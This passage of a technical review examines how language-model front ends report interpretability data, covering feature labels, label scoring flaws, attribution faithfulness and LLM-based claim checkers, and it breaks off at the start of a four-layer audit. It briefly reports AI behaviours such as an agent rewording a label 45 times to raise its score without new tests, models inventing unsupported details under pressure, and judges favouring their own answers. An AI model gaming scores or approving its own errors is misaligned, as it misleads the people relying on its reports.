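The difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 37 reversals in 39 cases. Kochelka and colleagues asked models to repeat a fact, while Van den Bulck and colleagues asked them to explain why a decision had gone against someone. Even GPT-4o mini got 95.5% of the values right in that test. Its expectations interfered most when it had to explain what a value meant for the outcome.

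The model's generation also matters. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 language models to mark answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. The models were still supposed to accept any answer that matched it. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often rejected answers that matched a false reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

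#### After the model has already answered

Earlier turns of a conversation can make a model less likely to follow new text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a false statement, such as the wrong director for a film, and a question about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4% of the time.

In another version, the model first answered the question from memory. The next message said that a new source disagreed, then gave the false statement. Claude now followed the statement 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. For the best-known facts, both rates were just over 70%. DeepSeek V3 followed the statement only about half the time overall.

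In ordinary conversation, it is sensible for a model to stick with a correct answer when a new source is wrong, but the same tendency can cause errors in a front end. Suppose the model answers a general question about name-copying heads from memory, and the user then asks about a particular head whose record differs from that answer. The earlier answer is still in the conversation, and the model may follow it instead of the record.

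The instruction strongly affects whether a model follows the document in its prompt. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to answer only from the document, all of them did so essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false document less than 8% of the time. This test did not include an earlier answer from the model, so the instruction might not fully cancel the effect of one. It takes almost no effort to repeat the document-only instruction in every turn, next to the current record.

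#### When the record is silent

Missing information may now be a bigger problem than conflicting information. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave them the names of 995 public figures. In October 2026, they asked three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) to state each person's occupation, age group and country using only the text.

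When the text contradicted the facts about the famous person, for example by describing someone with an actor's name as a plumber, no model gave the remembered answer. When the text omitted these details, Claude and Gemini correctly replied that they could not tell. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time, age group 14.9% and country 6.8%, but never did this with invented names. For example, given a sentence about Sheryl Crow's long walks and vegetable garden, it answered that the person worked in entertainment.

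Of the details that Luna added in this way, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so a reviewer who checked them against an encyclopedia would have approved nearly all of them, although the text supported none. The same could happen with a well-known attention head. If its record has no label, a front-end model could add the head's published role. The answer would probably be correct, but it would still be a hallucination, and the user might think the role was found in this analysis when it came from a different version of the model.

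Pressure to answer made the problem worse. Luna's rate for occupations rose to 25.7% when the prompt included a threat to remove inaccurate annotators, and to 29.3% when it included a promise of a bonus for every specific answer. An instruction such as "always give the user a helpful answer" might have a similar effect, though Wang and Song did not test that wording.

Two simple measures brought Luna's rate to zero. One was to remind Luna that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. The other was to replace the name with a neutral placeholder. The reminder also made Luna more reluctant to state a person's gender, even when it was clear from the text.

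### A swap test for the invented record

A designer can test whether a front-end model follows its records by changing a record and asking the same question again. If the answer changes to match, the model is using the record.

The simplest version changes only the label of feature 4071, from "days of the week" to "months of the year". The user asks what the feature responds to. A front-end model that ignores the record's label might still answer "days of the week". It could have inferred this from the top tokens "Monday" and "Tuesday", which are still in the record, but it cannot have remembered it, since the feature is imaginary. The best answer would give the new label and point out that the tokens don't fit it.

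Because of this ambiguity, the test also needs versions in which the whole record matches the new label. The table lists a workable set.

| Version | Change to the record (invented) | Answer that follows the record |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Label "days of the week"; the feature raises "morning" |
| Label only | Label "months of the year" | Gives the new label and mentions the mismatch with the tokens |
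| Consistent swap | Label "months of the year"; tokens "January", "June", "deadline" | Label "months of the year" |
| Unlikely swap | Label "kinds of cheese"; tokens "cheddar", "brie", "deadline" | Label "kinds of cheese" |
| Reversed effect | Removal raises "morning" from 0.42 to 0.47 | The feature lowers "morning" on this prompt |
| Blank field | No removal test | The record does not show the effect on "morning" |

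The unlikely swap is there because Lee and colleagues found that most models handled random replacements worse than plausible ones. The reversed effect is probably the most useful version, because it tests the kind of error that was most common in weaker models and because a program can grade the answer if the front-end model has to choose between "raises" and "lowers".

One record is not enough to measure anything, so the designer would repeat this with a few hundred. Following Lee and colleagues, the main result is the difference between two accuracies:

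gap = accuracy with original records − accuracy with changed records

Suppose a front-end model gives the right direction for 198 of 200 original records, but for only 180 when the effect in those records is reversed. Accuracy falls from 99% to 90%, a gap of 9 percentage points. Random errors would be about equally common in both sets, so a gap this large suggests that the model's prior expectations cause some of the errors. The blank version needs a separate count of how often the model states an effect that the record does not contain.

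A test with feature 4071 can show the influence of expectations but not of memorised research. To detect memorised research, the test also needs well-known components, such as head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, and obscure ones of the same type. Each record should appear once with the component's real name and once with a neutral name, such as "component A". If the model adds the role "name mover" to a blank record only when the real name is given, the role came from memory.

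Neutral names could also stay in place after the test. The front-end model would write about "component A", and a program would put the real layer and head number into the finished answer. If the user's question names the head, the program would have to replace the name there too. The model might still recognise a famous circuit from its example prompts, such as those about Mary, John and a drink.

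The test should also cover conversations. In one version, the front-end model sees only the changed record. In another, it first answers from the original record and then receives the changed one as an update, as happens when researchers relabel a feature while a user is asking about it. If the gap is larger in the second version, the program should remove outdated answers from the conversation, or mark them as outdated, before the model answers again.

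## Whether the stored results are right

A front-end model that reports a record accurately will still mislead the user if the record is wrong. Better retrieval and stricter instructions can't fix this, because often nothing in the prompt reveals the mistake.

Labels deserve the closest look, since they are usually the first thing a user reads about a feature.

### An audit of 50 labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels of the first 50 features in an autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and found that 19 failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the labels using Delphi, the open-source labelling software that Paulo and colleagues released. To pass, a label had to cover most of the feature's activity, stay within a sentence or two, hold in edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output.

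| Problem | Labels | Example | What a user would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sensitivity (too broad or too narrow) | 7 | Feature 20: long lists of tokens that missed a pattern around paragraph breaks | Wrong answers about some texts |
| Missed that the feature concerns output | 7 | Feature 11: describes the input, though the feature anticipates a word related to applications | An incomplete or misleading account of its role |
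| Factual error | 2 | Feature 36: "short substrings", though the feature responds to tokens ending in "u" | A wrong answer to almost any question |
| Unclear wording | 3 | Feature 44: 89 words for a pattern that a person described in 14 | A true answer that is hard to use |

Although 38% of the labels failed a criterion, the auditors classed only 4% as factually wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't make this distinction when they call all automatic labels for output features wrong. Such a label can correctly describe the texts that activate the feature, and it misleads mainly when someone asks what the feature does.

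The audit covered only 50 features, so sampling error alone means the true failure rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. Parkhamchuk and Payne also set the criteria and did the judging themselves.

### What a label score measures

Delphi can score labels without a human judge. In detection, a language model called the scorer reads the label and a passage, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, a program marks some tokens in the passage, and the scorer decides whether they are what the label describes. A common summary of the scorer's decisions is

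balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

Guessing scores 0.5. A label that names the right tokens but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. People's ratings of 81 labels correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

Suppose the score of 0.81 for feature 4071 came from a detection test with 100 active and 100 inactive passages. The scorer might have accepted 66 of the active passages, mostly ones with day names, and rejected 96 of the inactive ones. That gives ½ (0.66 + 0.96) = 0.81. So a label can score well while missing about a third of the passages on which the feature is active.

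### Why careful labels scored lower

Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked interpretability researchers to label features by hand. These researchers could try their own prompts on Neuronpedia and steer the model, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. On the 27 features that all methods labelled, the human labels scored worst.

| Label writer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
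|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent that ran its own tests | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The embedding score measures whether a label is closer in meaning to active passages than to inactive ones. The human labels nearly matched the others on this score, so almost all of the gap comes from the two tests in which a language model applies the label.

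Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer had trouble with qualifications. The researchers had looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, and their labels covered exceptions and effects on the output. For feature 1, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Because the human label includes everything in Delphi's, it could score lower only if the scorer misapplied it or if the extra phrases matched passages where the feature was inactive. For feature 11, the human label correctly named the effect on the output and scored 55%, while Delphi's label described the input and scored 85.5%.

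Another possible explanation is that some of the human labels were poor. One scored about 30% on detection, well below chance, although Parkhamchuk and Payne say it held up when they tested it by hand. The scorer was also a small model, and a stronger one might handle long labels better.

Choosing labels by score alone is still risky. A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several labelling strategies and keeping the highest-scoring label. The agent once tried 45 rewordings of a label to gain 2 percentage points, without running any new tests. A store that keeps only the highest-scoring labels will tend to drop the qualifications a careful reader would want.

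### Showing the score as confidence

Displaying the score of 0.81 as "81% confident" would be wrong, because the score is neither the probability that the label is true nor the probability that a prediction from the label is correct.

The feature was active in half of the passages in the detection test, a far higher share than in ordinary text. Suppose it is active in 100 of 1,000 ordinary passages. At the same rates, the scorer would accept 66 of those and 36 of the 900 inactive ones, so it would be right about 65% of the time when it predicted that the feature was active. A front end can avoid misleading users by reporting the counts: "Using the label, the scorer correctly accepted 66 of 100 active passages and wrongly accepted 4 of 100 inactive ones."

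The score also depends on the feature. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison, the best label averaged 91.6% for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activity, and 76.7% for features where no token accounted for even a tenth. Each group had only five features, but the difference suggests that a low score can mean the feature is hard to describe rather than badly described.

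#### Scores change when someone repeats the test

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much label scores change with choices that should hardly matter. They used features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and calculated

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within the same feature)

The value is near 1 if each feature gets roughly the same score when someone repeats the test, and near 0 if the first set of scores is almost no help in predicting the second.

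When van der Ben and colleagues drew new example texts at random from the same corpus, the reliability of detection scores was only 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus. Rewording the label affected detection scores much less, with reliability of 0.82 and 0.93. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when the label was reworded, at 0.24 and 0.27, although they agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' test.

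Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four corpora, but the ten highest-scoring features on one draw of texts overlapped with the top ten on another draw about as much as chance would predict. A front end that sorted features by detection score would therefore show them in a largely random order.

These figures come from one scorer and one layer in each model, so other stores may be more stable. The remedy is to repeat the test with several draws and show the range. Van der Ben and colleagues also recommend reporting the corpus, the number of example texts and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the model that wrote the labels, and at least one measure of stability.

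#### A high score without reading the label

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found a flaw in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. In active passages, the software marks only tokens with fairly strong activity, on average 1.9 of them. In inactive passages, it marks a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens, on average 3.6. Given this fixed number, a rule that counts the marks can usually distinguish the two kinds of passage without using the label.

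On 500 features of GPT-2 Small, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. On another 500 features, a version that used only the marks scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

This doesn't show that the language models counted marks. Chen rebuilt the tests so that counting no longer helped, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, hardly changed. The original scores may therefore be valid, but a high score on those tests isn't enough to prove that the model didn't count marks.

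A better control is to score each feature with a label that belongs to another feature. Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model, which predicted activity token by token on newly cut passages. Its predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.33 on average with the right labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones. That gap is evidence that the labels carry information. A record could store both scores for its feature, so that a user who saw 0.81 would also see what a random label scored on the same passages.

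### Features that miss their own concept

Even an accurate description of the example texts may not predict how the feature behaves on new ones. Feature sensitivity is the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to those known to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured it without using labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating passages and asked for ten similar new ones. They measured sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated the feature.

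Some features might have scored low because the new passages were poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people passages that had activated a feature and passages that had not, without telling them which were which. People rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth. Parkhamchuk and Payne overstate this result when they cite the study as finding poor sensitivity in the majority of interpretable features, since the 82 are only about 6% of the 1,347.

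Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. The real figures may be lower, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped activating when they shortened the example texts. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders.

If feature 4071 had low sensitivity, it might be active on "See you on Monday" but not on "The shop opens on Monday". The label "days of the week" would then fit every stored example, but a front end would be wrong to conclude that the feature is active whenever a text mentions a day.

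Sometimes the label is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as instructions for web development. Texts written to match that label did not activate the feature, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Writing a few new texts from each label and running them through the subject model would have exposed both mistakes.

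The choice of examples helps explain such errors. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations are precise but miss much of the weaker activity. Labels based on the full range cover more but can become too vague to be useful. No sampling method avoids both problems, so a front end should show example texts alongside the label, including some with weak activity.

### What a feature does to the output

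A label based on activating texts can also be a poor guide to what happens when someone changes the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore introduced intervention scoring, which uses text that the subject model writes while a program strengthens the feature:

S = average log p(label | text with the feature strengthened) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

Here p is the probability that a scorer assigns to the label after reading the text. A high S means the label fits what the model writes when the feature is stronger. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher S. One of them made the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fitted its inputs. A front end that hid features with low fuzzing scores would therefore hide some whose effects are easy to explain.

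The effect can also change with the strength of the intervention. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When they strengthened the feature, the model dropped the disclaimers and began to write like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Weakening a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B made the model speak coherently as a collective "we". The label described how each feature behaves near its normal level, but not at every strength.

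Descriptions of neurons raise the same doubt. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite 2023 work by Huang and colleagues that found little causal effect behind even high-confidence descriptions.

### Experts' findings can be doubtful too

Even human researchers' descriptions of well-known attention heads may be unreliable, though a front end might treat them as settled. Earlier research had called head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. Experiments by Haklay and colleagues' agent did not consistently show this pattern, so the researchers examined the head on 150 passages of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

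The original description could still be accurate for the prompts the earlier researchers studied, like the one about Mary and John, where the head may behave more consistently. Even on general text, 42% is a strong tendency, since a passage usually contains many other tokens the head could attend to. But an answer that the head "attends to the previous token" would be wrong about more than half of those passages.

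Other expert findings held up better. Haklay and colleagues swapped weights between pairs of attention heads and measured how much the subject model's predictions changed, since heads that do the same job should be nearly interchangeable. They then scored groupings of heads on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means tighter and more distinct groups. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The published roles therefore seem to reflect real differences between heads, even if some of the boundaries are loose.

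The best record of an expert finding would include the researchers' description, the prompts they used, and the results of any later tests. For this head, the front end could then report both the published name and the 42%.

### Attribution scores and causal tests

Attribution scores can also be wrong, though they look more objective than labels because they are numbers. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, whose main correlations came up earlier, used film reviews and GPT-2 Small. The study trained a small classifier to predict from the autoencoder's features whether a review was positive, then used SHAP and two gradient-based methods to score how much each feature contributed to the prediction. For the causal test, it changed features inside GPT-2 itself and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

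The three methods agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but much less with the measured effects. A front end that told users a result was reliable because several attribution methods agreed on it would be treating a shared error as confirmation.

Averaging SHAP scores over many sentences made the direction of a feature's effect harder to recover. A feature can push one sentence towards "wonderful" and another towards "awful". Among active features, scores for single sentences correlated weakly and positively with the direction of the measured effect (0.09 to 0.14), while averaged scores correlated negatively with it (−0.31 to −0.44). A record that stores only the average could therefore lead to the wrong answer about a particular prompt.

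The methods were also better at detecting additions than deletions. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time after an edit that added a positive or negative clause, but 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, after an edit that deleted the only emotional word. A low attribution score is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter.

These results cover one small model, one layer and one task. The test is also mismatched, because the SHAP scores explain the classifier while the interventions change GPT-2. SHAP may have described the classifier correctly, but users of a front end want to know about the subject model, and a record can easily omit which of the two a score explains.

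### Matching the wording to the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels. An associational claim is that two things occur together. An interventional claim is about what happens when someone changes one of them. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been changed. Evidence at one level does not by itself justify a claim at a higher one.

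Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If activity in one of the model's layers predicts refusals, researchers can conclude that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that it produces the refusal. If changing that activity changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. This result doesn't show that the layer is the only mechanism involved, or that it works against new kinds of attack.

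Joshi and colleagues place automatic labels at the lowest level, because a label's score shows only that the description predicts activity. Research papers often word such findings more strongly. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers, and none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. A front-end model that copies the wording of published research will repeat its overstatements.

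The table applies these levels to invented results for feature 4071 and an attention head.

| Evidence in the record (invented) | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Label with a detection score | "The label predicts fairly well which passages activate the feature" | "The model uses this feature to represent days" |
| Attribution score | "This method ranks the feature third for this output" | "This feature is the third-largest cause of the output" |
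| Removal test on one prompt | "On this prompt, removing the feature lowered the probability of 'morning'" | "The feature makes the model predict times of day" |
| Removal tests on 50 prompts | "The probability fell on 31 of the 50 prompts" | "The feature usually raises 'morning' in any text" |
| Expert description of an attention head | "Researchers described the head this way on one set of prompts" | "The head always does this" |

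A program can store the type of evidence with each result and supply the matching verb, such as "predicts" for a label and "lowered" for a removal test. When the language model writes the answer in its own words, the program can put the permitted wording next to the result in the prompt.

Consider a user who asks what feature 4071 does. An answer based on the label alone might be:

"Feature 4071 detects days of the week and helps the model predict words like 'morning'."

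With the counts from the detection test added to the record, a better answer would be:

Feature 4071 in layer 12 has the automatically generated label "days of the week". In one test, the label matched 66 of 100 passages on which the feature was active and 4 of 100 on which it was not. One of the feature's top tokens, "deadline", does not fit the label. The record has a removal test on only one prompt, where removing the feature lowered the probability of "morning" from 0.42 to 0.37.

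The second answer is longer, so a beginner may want to see only its first and third sentences, with the rest one click away. The interface should also show example texts, especially the 34 active passages that the scorer rejected. Many of them would probably mention deadlines and appointments, so a user who read a few could see what the label leaves out.

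## How answers are checked against the source and what the checks miss

A front end may produce thousands of answers a day, far more than people can review, so designers use automatic checks that compare each answer with the record. Letting a model write freely can still be risky, because at best these checks show that an answer is faithful to the record, and the record may be wrong.

### The common method

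Most checkers work in roughly four steps:

1. A language model, the extractor, splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The extractor turns each claim into structured data, such as the name of a field and the value that the answer gives for it.
3. A program compares the structured data with the record.
4. A language model acting as judge decides whether the record supports the claims that the program can't compare.

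Suppose the front-end model writes this about the invented record:

"Feature 4071 is labeled 'days of the week'. On the one prompt tested, removing it lowered the probability of 'morning' from 0.42 to 0.37, so the model relies heavily on this feature."

| Claim | Structured data (invented) | Checker | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is "days of the week" | label: "days of the week" | Program | Supported |
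| The test covered one prompt | prompts: 1 | Program | Supported |
| Removal changed the probability of "morning" from 0.42 to 0.37 | before: 0.42, after: 0.37 | Program | Supported |
| The model relies heavily on the feature | None | Judge | Not supported |

The program's verdicts are reliable as long as the extraction is correct. The record has no field for interpretations, so these harder cases go to the judge.

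How the extractor splits the answer into claims also affects what the checks miss. A claim with several parts can pass on partial evidence, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes as a recurring error. Splitting too finely can strip a statement of its context, a risk that *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries to reduce. In the example, the extractor could make "on the one prompt tested" a separate claim. The remaining claim, "removing feature 4071 lowers the probability of 'morning'", would sound like a general rule but still match the numbers in the record.

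*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims improved fact-checking when each part had its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. Otherwise, splitting could make no difference to fact-checking or make it worse. Matching each part to its own evidence should be easier with interpretability records than with web pages, since each field has a name and holds one kind of result.

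### ELIA's checker

ELIA, the web application that explains heatmaps and circuit graphs, uses this method with one language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, in every role. The model writes the explanation, extracts the claims, and judges those that the program cannot check, such as "Early layers handle syntax". The program recomputes similarity rankings, looks up stored activation values, and checks which features are connected in the graph. The user sees whether each claim was verified or contradicted, along with the evidence.

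*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* gives these results:

| Analysis | Verified claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 181 of 204 | 88.7% |
| Function vectors | 150 of 155 | 96.8% |
| Circuits | 297 of 308 | 96.4% |
| All | 628 of 667 | 94.2% |

Eidt and Feldhus write that the circuit scores for their benchmark prompts are "uniformly perfect", but their table lists 11 failed circuit claims. The description is wrong unless it refers to a smaller set of prompts.

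A verified claim can also be unfounded. ELIA's explanation of the circuit for "The capital of France is" included the claim that high activation levels "suggest a strong confidence in the model's output". The judge marked this as verified because it fitted the general principle that late layers combine information to finalise the output. But confidence concerns the output's probability, and the evidence for the verdict contains no probabilities or other numbers. A program could have looked up the probability that OLMo-2 gave to "Paris".

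The judge used similar principles for other claims about this circuit. It accepted that early layers process grammar and basic patterns, although the explanation also placed a feature for country capitals in layer 4. It accepted that middle layers develop abstract meaning, although several features in layer 21 had labels about the grammar of articles. For a claim about late layers, the judge cited a "data point" that was only a general statement: "This layer family synthesizes accumulated abstractions". Principles this general fit any arrangement of features, so they can't show that the explanation is right about this circuit.

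ELIA's program also sometimes approves claims that the evidence only partly supports. One attribution claim was that the token "of" connected "capital" to "France", "ensuring" that the model answered "Paris". The program marked the whole claim as verified because the token's average attribution score, 0.15, was above a threshold of 0.08. The score is evidence that the token had some influence, but not that it worked in this way. The extractor should have split the claim in two and left the part about how the token had its influence to the judge.

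### One model as writer and judge

A model checking its own answer can catch slips, such as a miscopied number, but it is much less likely to catch errors that come from its own mistaken beliefs. For example, a model that wrongly takes high activation as a sign of confidence may say so in its answer and then approve the claim because it still holds that belief.

In ELIA, Qwen also writes the feature labels. The program verified a claim about "country-related terms" in layer 10 by matching it to the label "Identifying country-related terms". This match shows only that Qwen repeated its own label correctly.

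Eidt and Feldhus acknowledge the risk of circularity, but say that the checker relies mostly on programmed comparisons and that the judge runs at temperature zero with a fixed seed, strict rules and a list of permitted synonyms. They conclude that this effectively prevents the model from confirming its own hallucinations.

The programmed comparisons work well for checking numbers and graph connections. The fixed settings make the verdicts repeatable but do not ensure they are correct. These rules did not fully solve the problem, since the claim about strong confidence passed with all of them in place.

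Research on whether models favour their own writing is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written an answer barely reduced this preference. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no such preference, but only one model judged its own summaries, and the design could have missed a small effect.

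Some apparent favouritism may be inability, since a judge that can't answer a question itself may pick the wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this and found that only 51% of earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant, although these made up about 90% of the total measured preference. For a front end, inability is just as harmful as favouritism, since the false claim passes in both cases.

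Using a different model as the judge is sensible and costs little more, but it will help less with plausible falsehoods, which other models may also mark as correct.

Asking a judge to rate the faithfulness of a whole explanation, without splitting it first, is also risky. *XAI-Arena* (2026) compared such ratings with technical measures for explanations from SHAP and LIME, a similar attribution method. The ratings followed the explanations' stability more closely than they followed a measure of faithfulness that removes the most important inputs first. This may be partly because SHAP was both more stable and better rated. The models' ratings also correlated with people's at 0.69, but people who read an explanation can't see inside the subject model either.

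### The accuracy formulas

For explanations of attribution scores, researchers can avoid the judge by checking only values, signs and ranks. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, calculated each kind of accuracy as

accuracy = Σ δ(x_j, x_j*) / (n − m)

Here x_j is what the explanation states about input variable j, and x_j* is the entry in the record. The term δ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and the sum covers only stated items. The explanation mentions n variables, and for m of them it omits the item in question. Van den Bulck and colleagues used the same formula for the results on rejected applicants.

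He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, changed the formula so that an unstated item counts as correct:

accuracy = (Σ δ(x_j, x_j*) + m) / n

They wanted to allow explanations to use words such as "many" or "some" in place of a number, which can be easier to read. But the change rewards vagueness, as an example with four variables shows:

| Explanation (invented) | Correct values | Wrong values | Unstated | Leaving out unstated values | Counting them as correct |
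|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States all four, one wrong | 3 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| States two, one wrong | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| Replaces the wrong value with "some" | 1 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| States no values | 0 | 0 | 4 | No score | 100% |

With the changed formula, an explanation that gets half of its numbers wrong scores as well as one that gets three out of four right, and an explanation without numbers gets a perfect score. The original formula is better but also has a flaw, because deleting the only wrong number can raise the score from 50% to 100%. With either formula, designers should report the score together with how many numbers the explanation stated.

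### Mistakes in extraction

These formulas are reliable only if the extractor interprets the explanation correctly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. They shuffled the SHAP scores among the variables, had GPT-4o write 60 explanations from the shuffled tables, and compared the extracted claims with the original tables. The checker flagged all 60 explanations. It also flagged eight of 60 explanations written by people, and seven of those eight contained a mistake or an ambiguity. That left one false alarm among 53 correct texts.

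The test was easier than ordinary use because shuffling usually puts several errors into an explanation, and the checker only had to catch one. A real answer may contain a single reversed sign among ten correct statements. Even for badly wrong texts, catching 60 out of 60 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%.

The same team also used the extractor in an early form of the swap test, reversing the signs and the order of importance in the table before giving it to four models. Between 15% and 31% of the signs in the explanations matched the original table, which the models had never seen. Ordinary errors would have produced about 4%. Comparing the explanations with the altered table reveals these silent corrections, but a judge that checked only whether an explanation made sense would probably prefer the corrected version.

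A variable's importance is the hardest thing to extract, because people and models rarely state it in numbers. In one example from He and Martens, an explanation lists four variables in the right order but introduces the last one with "most critically". The extractor ranked that variable second, which is a fair reading. In another text, one variable "slightly" improved a football team's chances and the next gave them a "minor" boost. Neither word is clearly stronger, so no extractor could recover the order with confidence.

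A front end can reduce this problem by requiring explicit wording, such as "the second most important feature". It also helps to withhold the record from the extractor, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did, because an extractor with access to the right value might report it even where the explanation was vague.

### Rewriting until the check passes

A checker can also send an answer back for correction. The researchers He and Martens built such a loop for explanations of predictions on five datasets, which covered exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. DeepSeek-V3 wrote four sets of 100 explanations, and He and Martens started from the worst set to leave room for improvement.

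In the simplest version, an extractor and a program check the four most important variables for errors. The feedback identifies the variable and the type of error, such as a wrong value for savings, but doesn't give the correct value. The writing model still has the original table and uses it to revise the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of unfaithful explanations fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two.

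Other models needed more help, so He and Martens tested a version with a critic that gives the writing model exact changes to make. In a further version, they had five models extract the claims and used the majority reading.

| Model | Error named only | With critic | With critic and five extractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 9 |
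| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 7 |

Each figure is the number of explanations, out of 100, that the checker still marked as unfaithful after two revisions. Some of these were false alarms. Claude leads in the first column, for example, partly because it reworded vague rankings in a way that made them easier to extract.

Voting helped most models but made DeepSeek's results worse, apparently because DeepSeek was the best extractor and the others outvoted it. He and Martens looked at 18 extraction mistakes that remained after the vote in the Claude-based systems. In 14 of them, one or two of the five models had read the text correctly, and in the other four none had.

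The fall from 30 to 3 is less certain than it looks, because the same extractor guided the revisions and produced the final score. He and Martens examined the false alarms but deliberately left missed errors out of the study. They considered it impractical to check all the approved explanations by hand, and pointed out that the 2024 test had found no misses, but that test did not include revised texts. Each revision that still contains an error is another chance for the extractor to miss it, and the loop stops as soon as that happens. A separate extractor, or people reading a sample of the approved texts, would give a fairer score.

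When He and Martens allowed nine revisions, most models stopped improving after the second. Extraction mistakes were the main remaining cause of error.

Adding an agent to improve the style clearly did harm. With Claude, 25 to 28 explanations were still unfaithful at the end, and in one of the two versions rank accuracy fell from 0.905 to 0.860. The style agent suggested grouping similar variables together, which broke the order of importance, and sometimes reversing an effect to match common sense. A front end should therefore run its factual check after the last edit to the wording.

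### An audit in four layers

An answer can pass every comparison with its source and still lead the reader to a bad decision. Pan, Meng and Suk measured this in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (August 2026). They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to estimate how much an intervention would help a person and to explain the estimate as a sum. In a simpler example, a student's probability of going to college is 0.31, which is the sum of the average (0.23), the effect of good mathematics results (+0.09), the effect of low family income (−0.02) and an unexplained remainder (+0.01).

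Their audit has four layers:

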